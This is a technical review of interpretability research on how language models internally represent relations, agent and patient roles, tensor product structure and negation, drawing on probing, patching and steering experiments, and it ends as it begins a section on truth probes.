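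Moving the relation index at "Perm" from 2 to 3 should make the model favour the city that Jose loves over the one where he lives. In all five domains, this steering lowered the model's score for the original answer and raised its score for the predicted one. Steering also worked on the entity index at the name, and on either index at the last token. Because the experimenters measured changes in scores and searched for a good steering strength $\alpha$, the results are much better evidence of the effect's direction than of how often the model would switch answers. In a separate test, disturbing the activations inside the subspace sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while the same disturbance in a random subspace had little effect.

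### An index does not name the relation

Peru has relation index 1 in "Greg was born in Peru and lives in Italy", but Italy has it in "Greg lives in Italy and was born in Peru". A readout based on the indices alone could therefore return only something like "Greg's relation 1 is Peru", and would still need a way to identify relation 1 as BornIn. The equivalent step is easy for entities because the name probe finds names in the order they appear, but there is no such probe for relations.

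The relation index is more than a count of words. Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, but not the first, so that a relation kept its index while appearing at a different point in later sentences. A projection learned from the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original texts with an $R^2$ of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. In 13 further patterns, where many entities lacked some relations, projections fitted to each pattern reached about 0.95.

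The subspace also contains some information about meaning. In one set of texts, Bob works as a coach but hates the idea of being an editor, a guard or a student. The last three jobs ended up close together in the subspace and away from "coach". This might help a readout to name relations, but closeness only indicates that two relations are alike, so one of them would still have to be identified first.

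Hernandez and colleagues (2023) studied linear relation decoding, approximating the step from a subject to its object, such as from a country to its capital, with one linear map per relation. Dai and colleagues point out that this line of work concerns facts a model learned in training and stores in its weights. A map learned from such facts could not give Greg's birthplace, which is arbitrary and appears only in the text. Dai and colleagues also cite Tehenan and colleagues (2025), who found linear representations of spatial information, which are relevant to relations such as "to the left of". Spatial relations may be a special case, though, because a readout that had the positions of two objects could compute their relative placement without decoding any relation between them.

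### Transfer to other texts

A projection that finds the cells in texts about cities does not reliably find them in texts about jobs. Dai and colleagues repaired much of this by adding a translation vector, the average difference between activations in the two domains for the same cell:

$$\Delta^{(e,r)} = \operatorname{mean}\left(h_{\text{city}}^{(e,r)} - h_{\text{job}}^{(e,r)}\right)$$

After this shift, the projection for cities predicted the indices in the other domain much better, which suggests that the grids in different domains have a similar layout. Using the shift in a readout would be nearly circular, because the formula defines a separate vector for each cell, and choosing the right vector requires already knowing the value's cell. Dai and colleagues found that the translation vectors themselves carry some of the index information. For some pairs of domains, the vector alone predicted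 the indices better than the original activation did.

They also tried real documents from Re-DocRED, a dataset for extracting relations from text. The indices were easiest to recover from the documents that most resembled the training documents.

A comparison with the Hessian method was run on Tulu-2-13b, using texts about gender stereotypes from Feng and colleagues. A text might imply, for example, that the nurse is male and the CEO female. The table gives the share of correct pairings on 400 texts.

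| | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Hessian method | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Cell-based method | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The figures for the other two methods are estimates that Dai and colleagues read off a bar chart. Their own method also had an advantage because they trained its projection on labelled texts that used the same template with different words. The task was to decide which of two people is female, which requires only the entity index. The comparison therefore suggests that the method works for binding in general, but it doesn't test whether the method can separate one relation from another.

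### Longer lists and three ways of retrieving an item

Dai and colleagues' entity index is an ordinal position, and they used texts with only three entities. Their findings may not hold for longer texts, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a longer list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also show how models use words and pointers when position is unreliable.

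Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Just before it answers, the activation at the last token could hold the number of the group (the fourth), the word from the question ("Tim"), or a pointer to the answer. To separate these, the experimenters replaced that activation with one from a different run. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer to the original question:

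| Mechanism | What the patched activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful for a question such as "Who loves tea?" Because "Tim" comes before "tea", nothing in the activation at "Tim" can match "tea" in the question. Something has to lead from "tea" back to "Tim", and a pointer does this. To check that the patched activation held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in an activation from a text whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after it had retrieved its answer.

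In groups of three items, the reflexive mechanism was the main supplement to position when the question asked for the first item, and the lexical mechanism was the main supplement when it asked for the last. Both supplemented position when it asked for the middle item. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the predictions of gemma-2-2b-it with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely.

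For relations, this means that "Whom did Greg train?" and "Who trained Laura?" may depend on different information even though they are about the same fact. A readout modelled on one of the two routes could do well on patients and badly on agents. The experiments do not test direction itself, because each position in a group had its own list of possible fillers. For example, a drink can't love a person, so the fillers alone determine which one is the agent.

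### Evidence on agents and patients

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event, while "The author saved the lawyer" reverses it. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, built 94 sets of such sentences and compared the activations they produce in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all trained on word prediction alone. For most of the models they used the activation at the final full stop, which can draw on the whole sentence. In all four models, the activations for the original sentence were more similar to those for its reversal than to those for its passive paraphrase. Human participants who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the paraphrase to be more similar.

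An overall similarity score can miss information that occupies only a few dimensions, so a second experiment used a linear classifier. The sentences described acts of giving in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". The classifier used the difference between two sentences' activations to predict whether the giver and the recipient were the same in both. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on pairs from the other two. Chance accuracy is 50 percent, and most layers of most models stayed below 60 percent. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63 percent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which constructions were left out of training.

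This test is harder than reading out a role from a single sentence. Whether two things match is generally not a linear function of the two, so the classifier could fail even if a probe could identify the giver in each sentence separately. Poor results here are evidence against a strong and uniform code for roles in the activations at the full stop, but they do not rule out a code that is weaker or varies with the construction.

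The results were different for attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on every other token. Denning and colleagues ran the same kind of classifier on the attention weights between the main words of each sentence. They could do this only in BERT, where tokens can attend in both directions. The classifier reached 79 percent accuracy on one head near the top of the network, and was about equally accurate however much the two constructions differed. In most constructions, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, wherever the two stood in the sentence. The researchers did not intervene on this head, so it is unclear whether BERT relies on it.

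### Tensor product representations

One proposal for how a single vector could encode roles is much older than language models. In a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s, a sentence is a set of fillers (such as *Greg*) in roles (such as agent). Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role has a vector $r$. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other binds the two together, and the code for the sentence is the sum:

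$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Let Greg be $(3, 1)$ and Laura $(3, -1)$. The first number stands for what they have in common as people, and the second distinguishes them. Let the agent role be $(1, 0)$ and the patient role $(1, 1)$. "Greg trained Laura" then becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

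(The verb is left out to keep the matrix small.) To recover the agent, one needs a vector $u$ whose product with the agent role is 1 and whose product with the patient role is 0. Here that vector is $(1, -1)$, and multiplying by it unbinds the agent:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \text{Greg}$$

The vector $(0, 1)$ does the same for the patient and returns $(3, -1)$, which is Laura. For "Laura trained Greg", the bottom right entry of the matrix is $1$ instead of $-1$, and unbinding the agent gives Laura. Without the roles, the two sentences would be indistinguishable, since the vectors for the two people add up to $(6, 0)$ in either order. Unbinding is exact whenever no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

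The example also shows how a similarity score can miss roles. The cosine similarity between the matrices for the two opposite sentences is $44/46$, or 0.96. Suppose the code has a fifth number for the construction, 0 for active and 4 for passive. The similarity between "Greg trained Laura" and "Laura was trained by Greg" is then only 0.86. The opposite sentences score as more similar than the paraphrases, which is the order Denning and colleagues found, even though one can read the agent from the example's code without error.

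### Fitting the formula to language models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real activations have this form. They used 29,645 sentences such as "the linguist will see the student.", made from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The three roles were subject, verb and object. They then searched for filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ that would make the formula

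$$h \approx W\, \operatorname{vec}(T) + b$$

as accurate as possible, where $\operatorname{vec}(T)$ is the matrix $T$ written out as one long vector. On sentences held back from the fitting, it explained between 90 and 94 percent of the variance in three embedding models, which are trained to summarise a text in a single vector. For the language models, they fitted the final-layer activation at the full stop, and the shares were 71 percent for Qwen3-8B, 64 percent for OLMo-2-13B and 74 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Roughly a quarter to a third of what varies there is something else. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is lower because nothing trains a language model to use the full stop as a summary.

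Because unbinding is linear, a fitted formula can be turned into a probe for the subject or the object without further training. These probes were largely as accurate as ordinary trained ones. Both use the same set of filler vectors, so a readout built on them would not need separate detectors for *nurse* as subject and *nurse* as object. Zhang and McCoy also fitted the formula on sentences in which seven occupations never appeared as the subject and seven others never appeared as the object. In the embedding models, the formula explained 95 percent of the variance for sentences with these missing combinations, compared with 97 percent for sentences with combinations included in the fitting.

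Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the structure affects the language models' behaviour. The models had to complete prompts like "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the answer is "actor". Copying the right activation from a prompt about a linguist makes the model answer "linguist" instead. Replacement activations computed from Zhang and McCoy's formula had almost the same effects as the real ones at every layer and token, with correlations above 0.999. The intervention replaced one subject with another, but did not swap the subject and the object.

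The sentences in the fit are all active and have the same form, so the subject is always both the second word and the agent. The formula therefore cannot show whether the model encodes the subject, the second word or the agent. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used more varied sentences, some passive or with two clauses, and compared different definitions of a role in seven language models. To judge each definition, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop, and then gave that network the activation that the formula predicted. Roles based on a word's distance from the beginning and end of the sentence worked well in every model, while syntactic roles, such as subject and object, did much worse. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activation at the full stop mainly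 encodes word order.

The method may favour this conclusion somewhat, because the network had to return the words in their original order. The definitions compared for these sentences also did not include agent and patient. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that the "subject" found in uniform active sentences may be little more than the noun that came first.

### Why the findings are compatible

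If the full stop mostly encodes words in order, we would expect the other results at that token. When all the sentences are active, order determines the roles, so a formula with subject and object fits well and linear probes can read both. Across 12 constructions, the giver can come first, last or in between, so there is no reason to expect a linear classifier that has learned how order relates to roles in ten of them to be right about the other two.

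Such a code can still preserve everything about the event, because it also includes the words "was" and "by", which together with the order determine who did what. A model can work out the roles when a task requires it. In tests by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B turned active sentences into passive ones with 94 percent accuracy, and some of those sentences contained adjectives and relative clauses. The model may compute the roles by moving information between tokens, which would fit what Denning and colleagues saw in BERT's attention heads. Nobody has repeated the attention test on GPT-style models with these sentences, so it is unknown whether the same holds for them.

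The cells Dai and colleagues found are also compatible with all this. The researchers read the activation at the value, where the model has just processed the words that connect the value to its entity, and a value such as Berlin can fill only one of the two places in "lives in".

### What a relational readout would take in and return

A readout for relations would start from the detectors that propositional probes already have, and add one for words that express a relation, such as "trained". The binding step would then have to find an entity for each role. One simple design, which nobody seems to have tested, scores a relation word at token $v$ with a candidate agent at token $x$ and a candidate patient at token $y$:

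$$s(v, x, y) = Z_v^\top A\, Z_x + Z_v^\top P\, Z_y$$

The matrix $A$ matches relations with their agents, and $P$ matches them with their patients. Because $A$ and $P$ differ, exchanging $x$ and $y$ changes the score, unlike in the propositional probe, whose similarity is symmetric. The step would return the relation with its highest-scoring pair of entities, for example Trained(Greg, Laura), or nothing if every score is low. The output should be the same for the active and passive versions of a sentence, but should change if the agent and patient are swapped.

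It is hard to choose which token to read the relation from. At "trained", a GPT-style model has not yet processed "Laura", so only a shared label such as a binding vector could link the two. At the full stop, the model has processed the whole sentence, but a readout there would probably have to convert word order into roles itself. The readout would then be parsing the sentence, so its output would no longer be good evidence that the model had done so.

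Some relations would need more than this design offers:

| Sentence | Output wanted |
|---|---|
| Greg introduced Laura to Kevin. | Introduced(Greg, Laura, Kevin) |
| Greg is married to Laura. | MarriedTo(Greg, Laura), MarriedTo(Laura, Greg) |
| Greg trained Laura, and Laura trained Kevin. | Trained(Greg, Laura), Trained(Laura, Kevin) |

In the first sentence, any of the three people could fill any role, so there are six possible propositions. Existing experiments with three participants don't let every participant fill every role. Denning and colleagues swapped the man and the woman but kept the milk in the same role, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew each item in a group from a separate list.

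Marriage holds in both directions. Dai and colleagues included it among the relations they studied, but their texts state each marriage once, with one spouse as the entity and the other as the value. It is not known whether the model also encodes the reverse. A readout could add the second proposition by rule if it could identify the relation as marriage, but a relation index does not show which relation it stands for.

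In the last sentence, Laura is the patient of one event and the agent of another: Greg trains her, and she trains Kevin. In a tensor product representation with one agent role and one patient role, unbinding the agent would return the sum of Greg and Laura, and unbinding the patient would return the sum of Laura and Kevin. "Greg trained Kevin, and Laura trained herself" would have exactly the same code. To distinguish the two sentences, the roles would have to be specific to each event, such as "agent of the first training". Roles based on word position are specific in this way, since every word has its own position, but passives are again a problem because they change the positions of the agent and patient. Dai and colleagues list the case of an entity that later becomes a value as an open question.

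## Negation: how models encode what is denied

For "Greg is not a nurse", the lookup algorithm of Feng and colleagues probably returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse), the opposite of what the sentence means. If the job probe ignored denied jobs, the readout would instead return nothing, just as it does for a text that never mentions Greg's job. To report the denial, a readout needs a way to record it and a place in the activations to read it from.

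### Denied, unmentioned and replaced

The closed-world assumption gives the same verdict on "Greg is a nurse" for three quite different texts:

| Text | List of true facts | Closed-world verdict | What the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg is not a nurse. | none | false | denied |
| Greg lives in Peru. | LivesIn(Greg, Peru) | false | open |
| Greg is a physicist. | WorksAs(Greg, physicist) | false | denied only if nobody has two jobs |

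A readout of ordinary text therefore needs three values for each proposition: affirmed, denied and open. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021), which uses the notation of automated planning, writes such a state as a pair of sets

$$\hat{s} = (s^+, s^-)$$

where $s^+$ contains the affirmed propositions, $s^-$ contains the denied ones, and anything in neither set is unknown. "Greg is not a nurse" puts one proposition in $s^-$. With a list of 14 jobs, it leaves the other 13 open. "Greg is a physicist" puts one proposition in $s^+$ and, if each person has only one job, the other 13 in $s^-$. If a text contradicts itself, the same proposition can go in both sets, so the contradiction stays visible.

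Li and colleagues' probe already has three labels, but its "false" label covers more than explicit denials. For example, "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes contains(chest, apple) false without mentioning an apple. "False" is the right label for the world state, but such examples cannot show how a model encodes the word "not".

Two probes together can also give three values. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* gives an example text that mentions nine objects, including a jar that is in none of the boxes at the end. The location probe for the jar should return "not present", but so should the probes for 91 objects that the text never mentions. The study also has probes for whether the text mentioned each object, and combining these with the location probes singles out the jar. Removing an object is a change over time, but a readout could treat denial in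 the same way, with one probe for whether the text raises a proposition and another for whether it affirms or denies it.

### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

Zhou and colleagues put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might be "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with "dog" as the right answer, and the other "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", with "frog". They tested six base models (models not further trained to follow instructions), each with around 7 billion parameters.

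They measured accuracy and sensitivity separately. Let $\Delta(P)$ be the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "frog" on prompt $P$. The model answers the negated prompt $P_-$ correctly if $\Delta(P_-) > 0$. It is sensitive to negation if $\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$, where $P_+$ is the prompt without "not". If "frog" leads by 7 points on $P_+$ and by 1 point on $P_-$, the model is sensitive to negation but still incorrectly answers "frog" on $P_-$.

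| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

For the last column, Zhou and colleagues restricted the last token of the prompt so that, from a certain layer onwards, it could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. The best layer to start this restriction was always in the second half of the network, and by that layer accuracy on the prompts without "not" was already close to its normal level. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the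 best layer for each model on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

The training history of OLMo-2 suggests that an accuracy of about 50 percent on negated prompts reflects a bias rather than guessing. The model's accuracy on these prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it near 50 percent, whereas learning to favour the affirmative answer would push it lower.

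### Construction and suppression

There are two obvious ways for a model to find an animal that is not an amphibian. It could think of animals in general and push down the amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself favours mammals and birds, which they call construction. Their experiments, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, support this sequence:

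1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian".
2. Around layer 14 of 32, attention at the last token of the prompt collects a representation of the negated phrase as a whole.
3. The output of this attention promotes words that fit the negated phrase. It also pushes down words for the original concept, but less often.
4. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this into support for particular answers.
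5. Attention heads around layer 17 work against it by promoting the answer that would be right without "not".

The evidence for the second and fifth steps comes from interventions. Disabling attention at the last token around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy. The researchers call the heads responsible for the wrong answers "shortcut heads" because these heads seem to rely on which words usually go together.

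For the third step, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to an internal vector to see which words the vector promotes. The attention output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, check the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one word related to the negated phrase for more than 80 percent of prompts. It also found the original concept among the words pushed down for more than 30 percent of prompts.

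These figures favour construction, but the comparison is loose because one suitable word among 90 is enough to count, and far more words fit "not a gas" than are names for gas. The evidence for the fourth step is even more limited. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable features that promoted a suitable answer for 8 of them.

All these prompts also require the model to name something that fits the negated phrase. "Greg is not a nurse" does not require it to name Greg's actual job, so the model may not need to construct an alternative.

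### Promoting a favourite answer

Yoon and colleagues took questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After checks for grammar and meaning, they had 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions from six existing benchmarks, including some questions about images. The eight models they tested often gave the same answer with and without the negation. Among questions they had originally answered correctly, the models repeated their answer for between 37 percent (Gemma 3-27B-IT) and 71 percent (Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct). The closed models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 52 percent and 40 percent. When the answer changed, it was usually still of the right type, such as another city.

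Models repeated their original answer to the negated question more often when they were more confident in it. They also favoured certain answers to negated questions, and were especially likely to fail when the favoured answer was the one they had to avoid. Because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, some repeated answers may occur because the model treats "not" as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish this from a failure to process the word.

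Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B-IT, using cases where the model changed its answer. They traced the effect of "not" by replacing the information that attention carries between particular tokens. Replacing what went from "not" to "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 moved the model's preference about 15 percent of the way back to its original state. Replacing what went from "the capital of" to the last token in layers 22 to 25 moved it about 22 percent of the way back. Replacing what went directly from "not" to the last token moved it only 1.3 percent.

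Adding "not" changed the last token's activation in much the same direction for different questions. At layer 22, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. Subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases. This worked in both Gemma models they examined. In a test at one fixed layer, however, it had no visible effect on how often Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct gave its original answer, and only a small effect in Qwen3.5-9B. That layer was not the most effective for either model, so the difference between the model families may be smaller than it looks.

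After the signal arrives, heads that would retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain", other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city, and some MLP neurons promote a candidate such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote similar candidates whatever the original answer was. When the model fails and repeats its original answer, the same changes are weaker. One head reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36 to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 percent when it repeated it. Strengthening the changes in both heads and neurons eliminated about 42 percent of the repeated answers.

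### Where the two accounts conflict

Both accounts include a form of suppression and the promotion of an alternative. In both, "not" affects the words it applies to before it affects the end of the prompt. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", "the capital of" is part of the negated phrase, so the route Yoon and colleagues found fits the first step in the sequence Zhou and colleagues describe.

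The main conflict is over how the model chooses an alternative. The promoted words should depend on Asia if the model constructs a representation of "not in Asia", but mostly on the category if it promotes a favourite. Some of this difference may come from the questions. "Not in Asia" excludes many countries, so the model needs information about Asia to answer correctly, whereas "not the capital of Spain" excludes only one city, so nearly any other city is correct. One could test this by keeping the category fixed and varying what is excluded, for example by comparing "a country that is not in Asia" with "a country that is not in America".

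Zhou and colleagues attribute failures of negation to late heads that compete with the negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues think the mechanism itself is often too weak. Both explanations could be true. However, Yoon and colleagues found no evidence in any of the four models that the retrieval paths they identified support the original answer more strongly when negation fails than when it succeeds. It therefore remains unclear why confident answers are harder to reject.

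### Negation directions and features

The most relevant evidence for a readout comes from ordinary statements. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each language they averaged the difference in activations over 150 pairs,

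$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{neg}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{pos}}\right)$$

taking the activation either at the negated word, such as "finish", or at the end of the sentence. They then asked the model to translate new sentences and added or subtracted this direction at every token of the sentence, in a single layer.

For English sentences, adding the direction negated the translation in 87 to 99 percent of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 77 to 95 percent. A translation counted as a success only if it kept the rest of its content. Random directions typically had no effect. Directions taken from one language usually worked in the others, although some combinations were much weaker. The direction also affected negation expressed by words other than "not". In 44 cases where a model had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling", subtracting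 the direction reversed the meaning 68 percent of the time.

The same vector can therefore negate many different propositions, which suggests that a readout could separately detect a proposition's content and its polarity (whether the proposition is affirmed or denied). Polarity differs from truth, since "Paris is not in Spain" is negated and true. The interventions used two to six times the natural difference, so they are clearer evidence of what effect the direction can have than of how much a model normally relies on it.

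Nguyen and colleagues also found single sparse autoencoder features that could reverse polarity, one in each of three models. In Gemma-3-4B, the feature was active mainly at the negation word. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was active on words in the negated context, and in Qwen3.5-9B, on both. A readout could use a feature at "not" only to detect that a negation is present, while a feature active on a word in the negated context, such as "nurse", could help show what the negation applies to.

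In a further test on 216 longer, more natural sentences, the researchers changed only the tokens of the main clause. Using the English direction reversed the clause's polarity in at least 84 percent of cases in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, though Llama-3.1-8B did worse. An AI judge checked that the rest of the meaning stayed the same. Polarity therefore seems to be at least partly local to the clause. A readout would need this locality to process a text with several facts.

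Evidence from older models is weaker. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 individual dimensions of BERT's embeddings strongly associated with negation. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced much of GPT-2 Small's response to negation to a few attention heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation by the researchers' measure on their own sentences about abilities, but slightly more sensitive on an outside benchmark. The heads evidently affect how GPT-2 processes these sentences, but it is hard to call them a general circuit for negation when the effect reversed on the benchmark.

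### Where a readout could find the denial

In "Greg is not a nurse", the most promising place is the token "nurse". It expresses the job and comes after "not", so its activation can contain both. In the models Zhou and colleagues studied, information about "not" reaches the negated word by layer 4, and the features found by Nguyen and colleagues are in layers 4, 10 and 13 of their models. The propositional probes also read attributes in the middle layers, so a polarity probe could be a small addition to the existing algorithm. After the binding step has attached *nurse* to Greg, the probe would compute

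$$q = w \cdot Z_{\text{nurse}} + b$$

and put WorksAs(Greg, nurse) in $s^-$ if $q$ is positive and in $s^+$ otherwise. If no probe finds a job, every proposition about Greg's job stays open.

This would work only if the job probe still recognises *nurse* after "not". Some sentences would cause problems even if it does, as one can see from the word order alone:

| Text | Wanted output | Problem |
|---|---|---|
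| Greg, not Laura, is a nurse. | Greg affirmed, Laura denied | "Not" comes before "nurse" but applies to Laura. |
| Greg is not a nurse, but Laura is. | Greg denied, Laura affirmed | One occurrence of "nurse" needs two polarities. |
| That Greg is a nurse is false. | Greg denied | The denial comes after "nurse". |

In the last sentence, a GPT-style model has not yet processed "false" when it computes the activation at "nurse", so no probe at that token could detect the denial. A readout would have to use a later token and identify which earlier proposition is denied. The first two sentences show that polarity belongs to the pairing of a person and a job, which a single label on the word "nurse" cannot always express.

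### Whether a constructed alternative preserves the denial

The findings on construction suggest that the denied proposition may be hard to recover if a readout instead uses the end of the text, where the model has processed everything. If the activation for "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid", a probe for states of matter could return *solid*, treating a denial of one state as an assertion of another. "Not liquid" could also promote "solid", so the promoted word does not identify what the text denied.

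The mechanism described by Yoon and colleagues would lose even more information about what is denied. The negation signal is similar for different questions, so it shows only that something is denied. The model's favourite answer also depends little on what it has to exclude. If the favourite is "Paris", it could follow from "not Madrid" or "not Rome". On classical accounts of human comprehension, people represent the denied content and then reject it, which would keep the denied proposition available. A language model's final activation may not keep it available, although the tokens for "Spain" and "capital" still carry their own information.

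But the logit lens shows only which words a vector promotes, and the vector may contain other information. To check, one could train a probe at the full stop to identify which job a text denies, then test it on jobs held out of training. The test texts should include "Greg is not a nurse", "Greg is not a doctor", "Greg is a doctor" and "Greg lives in Peru". If the probe confuses "Greg is not a nurse" with "Greg is a doctor", the constructed alternative has replaced the denial, as far as a linear readout can detect. A readout at the full stop might then report that Greg is a doctor when the text never mentioned that job.

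### Scope: "Greg is not a nurse in Peru"

"Greg is not a nurse in Peru" can mean that Greg is in Peru and is not a nurse. It can also deny only the combination:

| | Greg is in Peru | Greg is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Greg is a nurse | ruled out | possible |
| Greg is not a nurse | possible | possible |

On this second reading, the sentence rules out that Greg is a nurse in Peru, but leaves open both his job and his location. If a polarity probe marked both *nurse* and *Peru* as denied, its output would be too strong, because "not (A and B)" is weaker than "not A and not B". If it marked only *nurse*, its output would mean that Greg isn't a nurse anywhere.

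Three values for each atomic proposition are therefore enough only if the vocabulary contains the right proposition. One solution is to use a three-place relation, so that the readout can return WorksAsIn(Greg, nurse, Peru) as denied. Another is to keep the whole set of situations that the text allows, as in the framework Li and colleagues borrow from formal semantics. That set excludes the denied combination and keeps the other three.

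No published experiment appears to test this kind of ambiguity on activations. Zhou and colleagues used templates with a single scope, and Nguyen and colleagues took their directions from single-clause sentences with one explicit negation. Yoon and colleagues removed examples in which the negation did not apply to the whole proposition. This excluded 17 percent of their original pairs, mostly those with "never", which can add a meaning about time. The filtering made their data cleaner, but because of it their findings cannot show how models represent differences in scope. These experiments also leave out words such as "nobody", which deny and quantify at once.

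### Double negation

"It is not true that Greg is not a nurse" means that Greg is a nurse, so a readout should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) as affirmed. A probe that only detects "not" would return it as denied.

If each "not" adds the same vector $m$ to the activation at "nurse", the polarity score changes by $w \cdot m$ for one negation and by $2\, w \cdot m$ for two. The second negation moves the score further toward "denied", when it should return it to the affirmed side. No single threshold can put zero and two negations on one side and one negation on the other. The model would need another step to cancel the negations, and a polarity probe would have to read the activation after that step.

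The existing evidence on double negation comes from models' outputs. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) used the fact that a pronoun can refer back to something only if the text has established that the thing exists. "It is red" can follow "Greg owns a car" or "It is not true that Greg doesn't own a car", but it is odd after "Greg doesn't own a car". All the models preferred the continuation after the positive sentence to the same continuation after the negated sentence, but three did not reliably prefer it after the double negation to after the single negation. Adding "in fact" to the continuation moved the double negation to first place and the positive sentence to last, even though the phrase should not affect what the pronoun can refer to. The models seem to respond partly to which phrases usually occur together.

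Nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on activations, but it would be simple to train a polarity probe on sentences with zero or one negation and then apply it to sentences with two. If the probe labels Greg's job as denied, it may be detecting the word "not". If it labels the job as affirmed, and also gives the right label when the second "not" applies to someone else, that would be good evidence that the model computes the proposition's polarity.

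## Truth probes: checking a supplied sentence instead of decoding one

A truth probe avoids the need to decode "not" and its scope. The researcher writes a candidate sentence, runs the model on it, and reads from the activations whether the model represents it as true. The sentence can contain any names, relations and operators that English allows, but the method misses any fact that nobody thinks to ask about. Most of the evidence also concerns facts about the world that models learned in training, such as which country a city is in, rather than what a particular text says.

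### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to choose which activations to probe for truth. They gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for the statement's truth at its last word and full stop.

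The simplest truth direction is the average activation of true statements minus the average activation of false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

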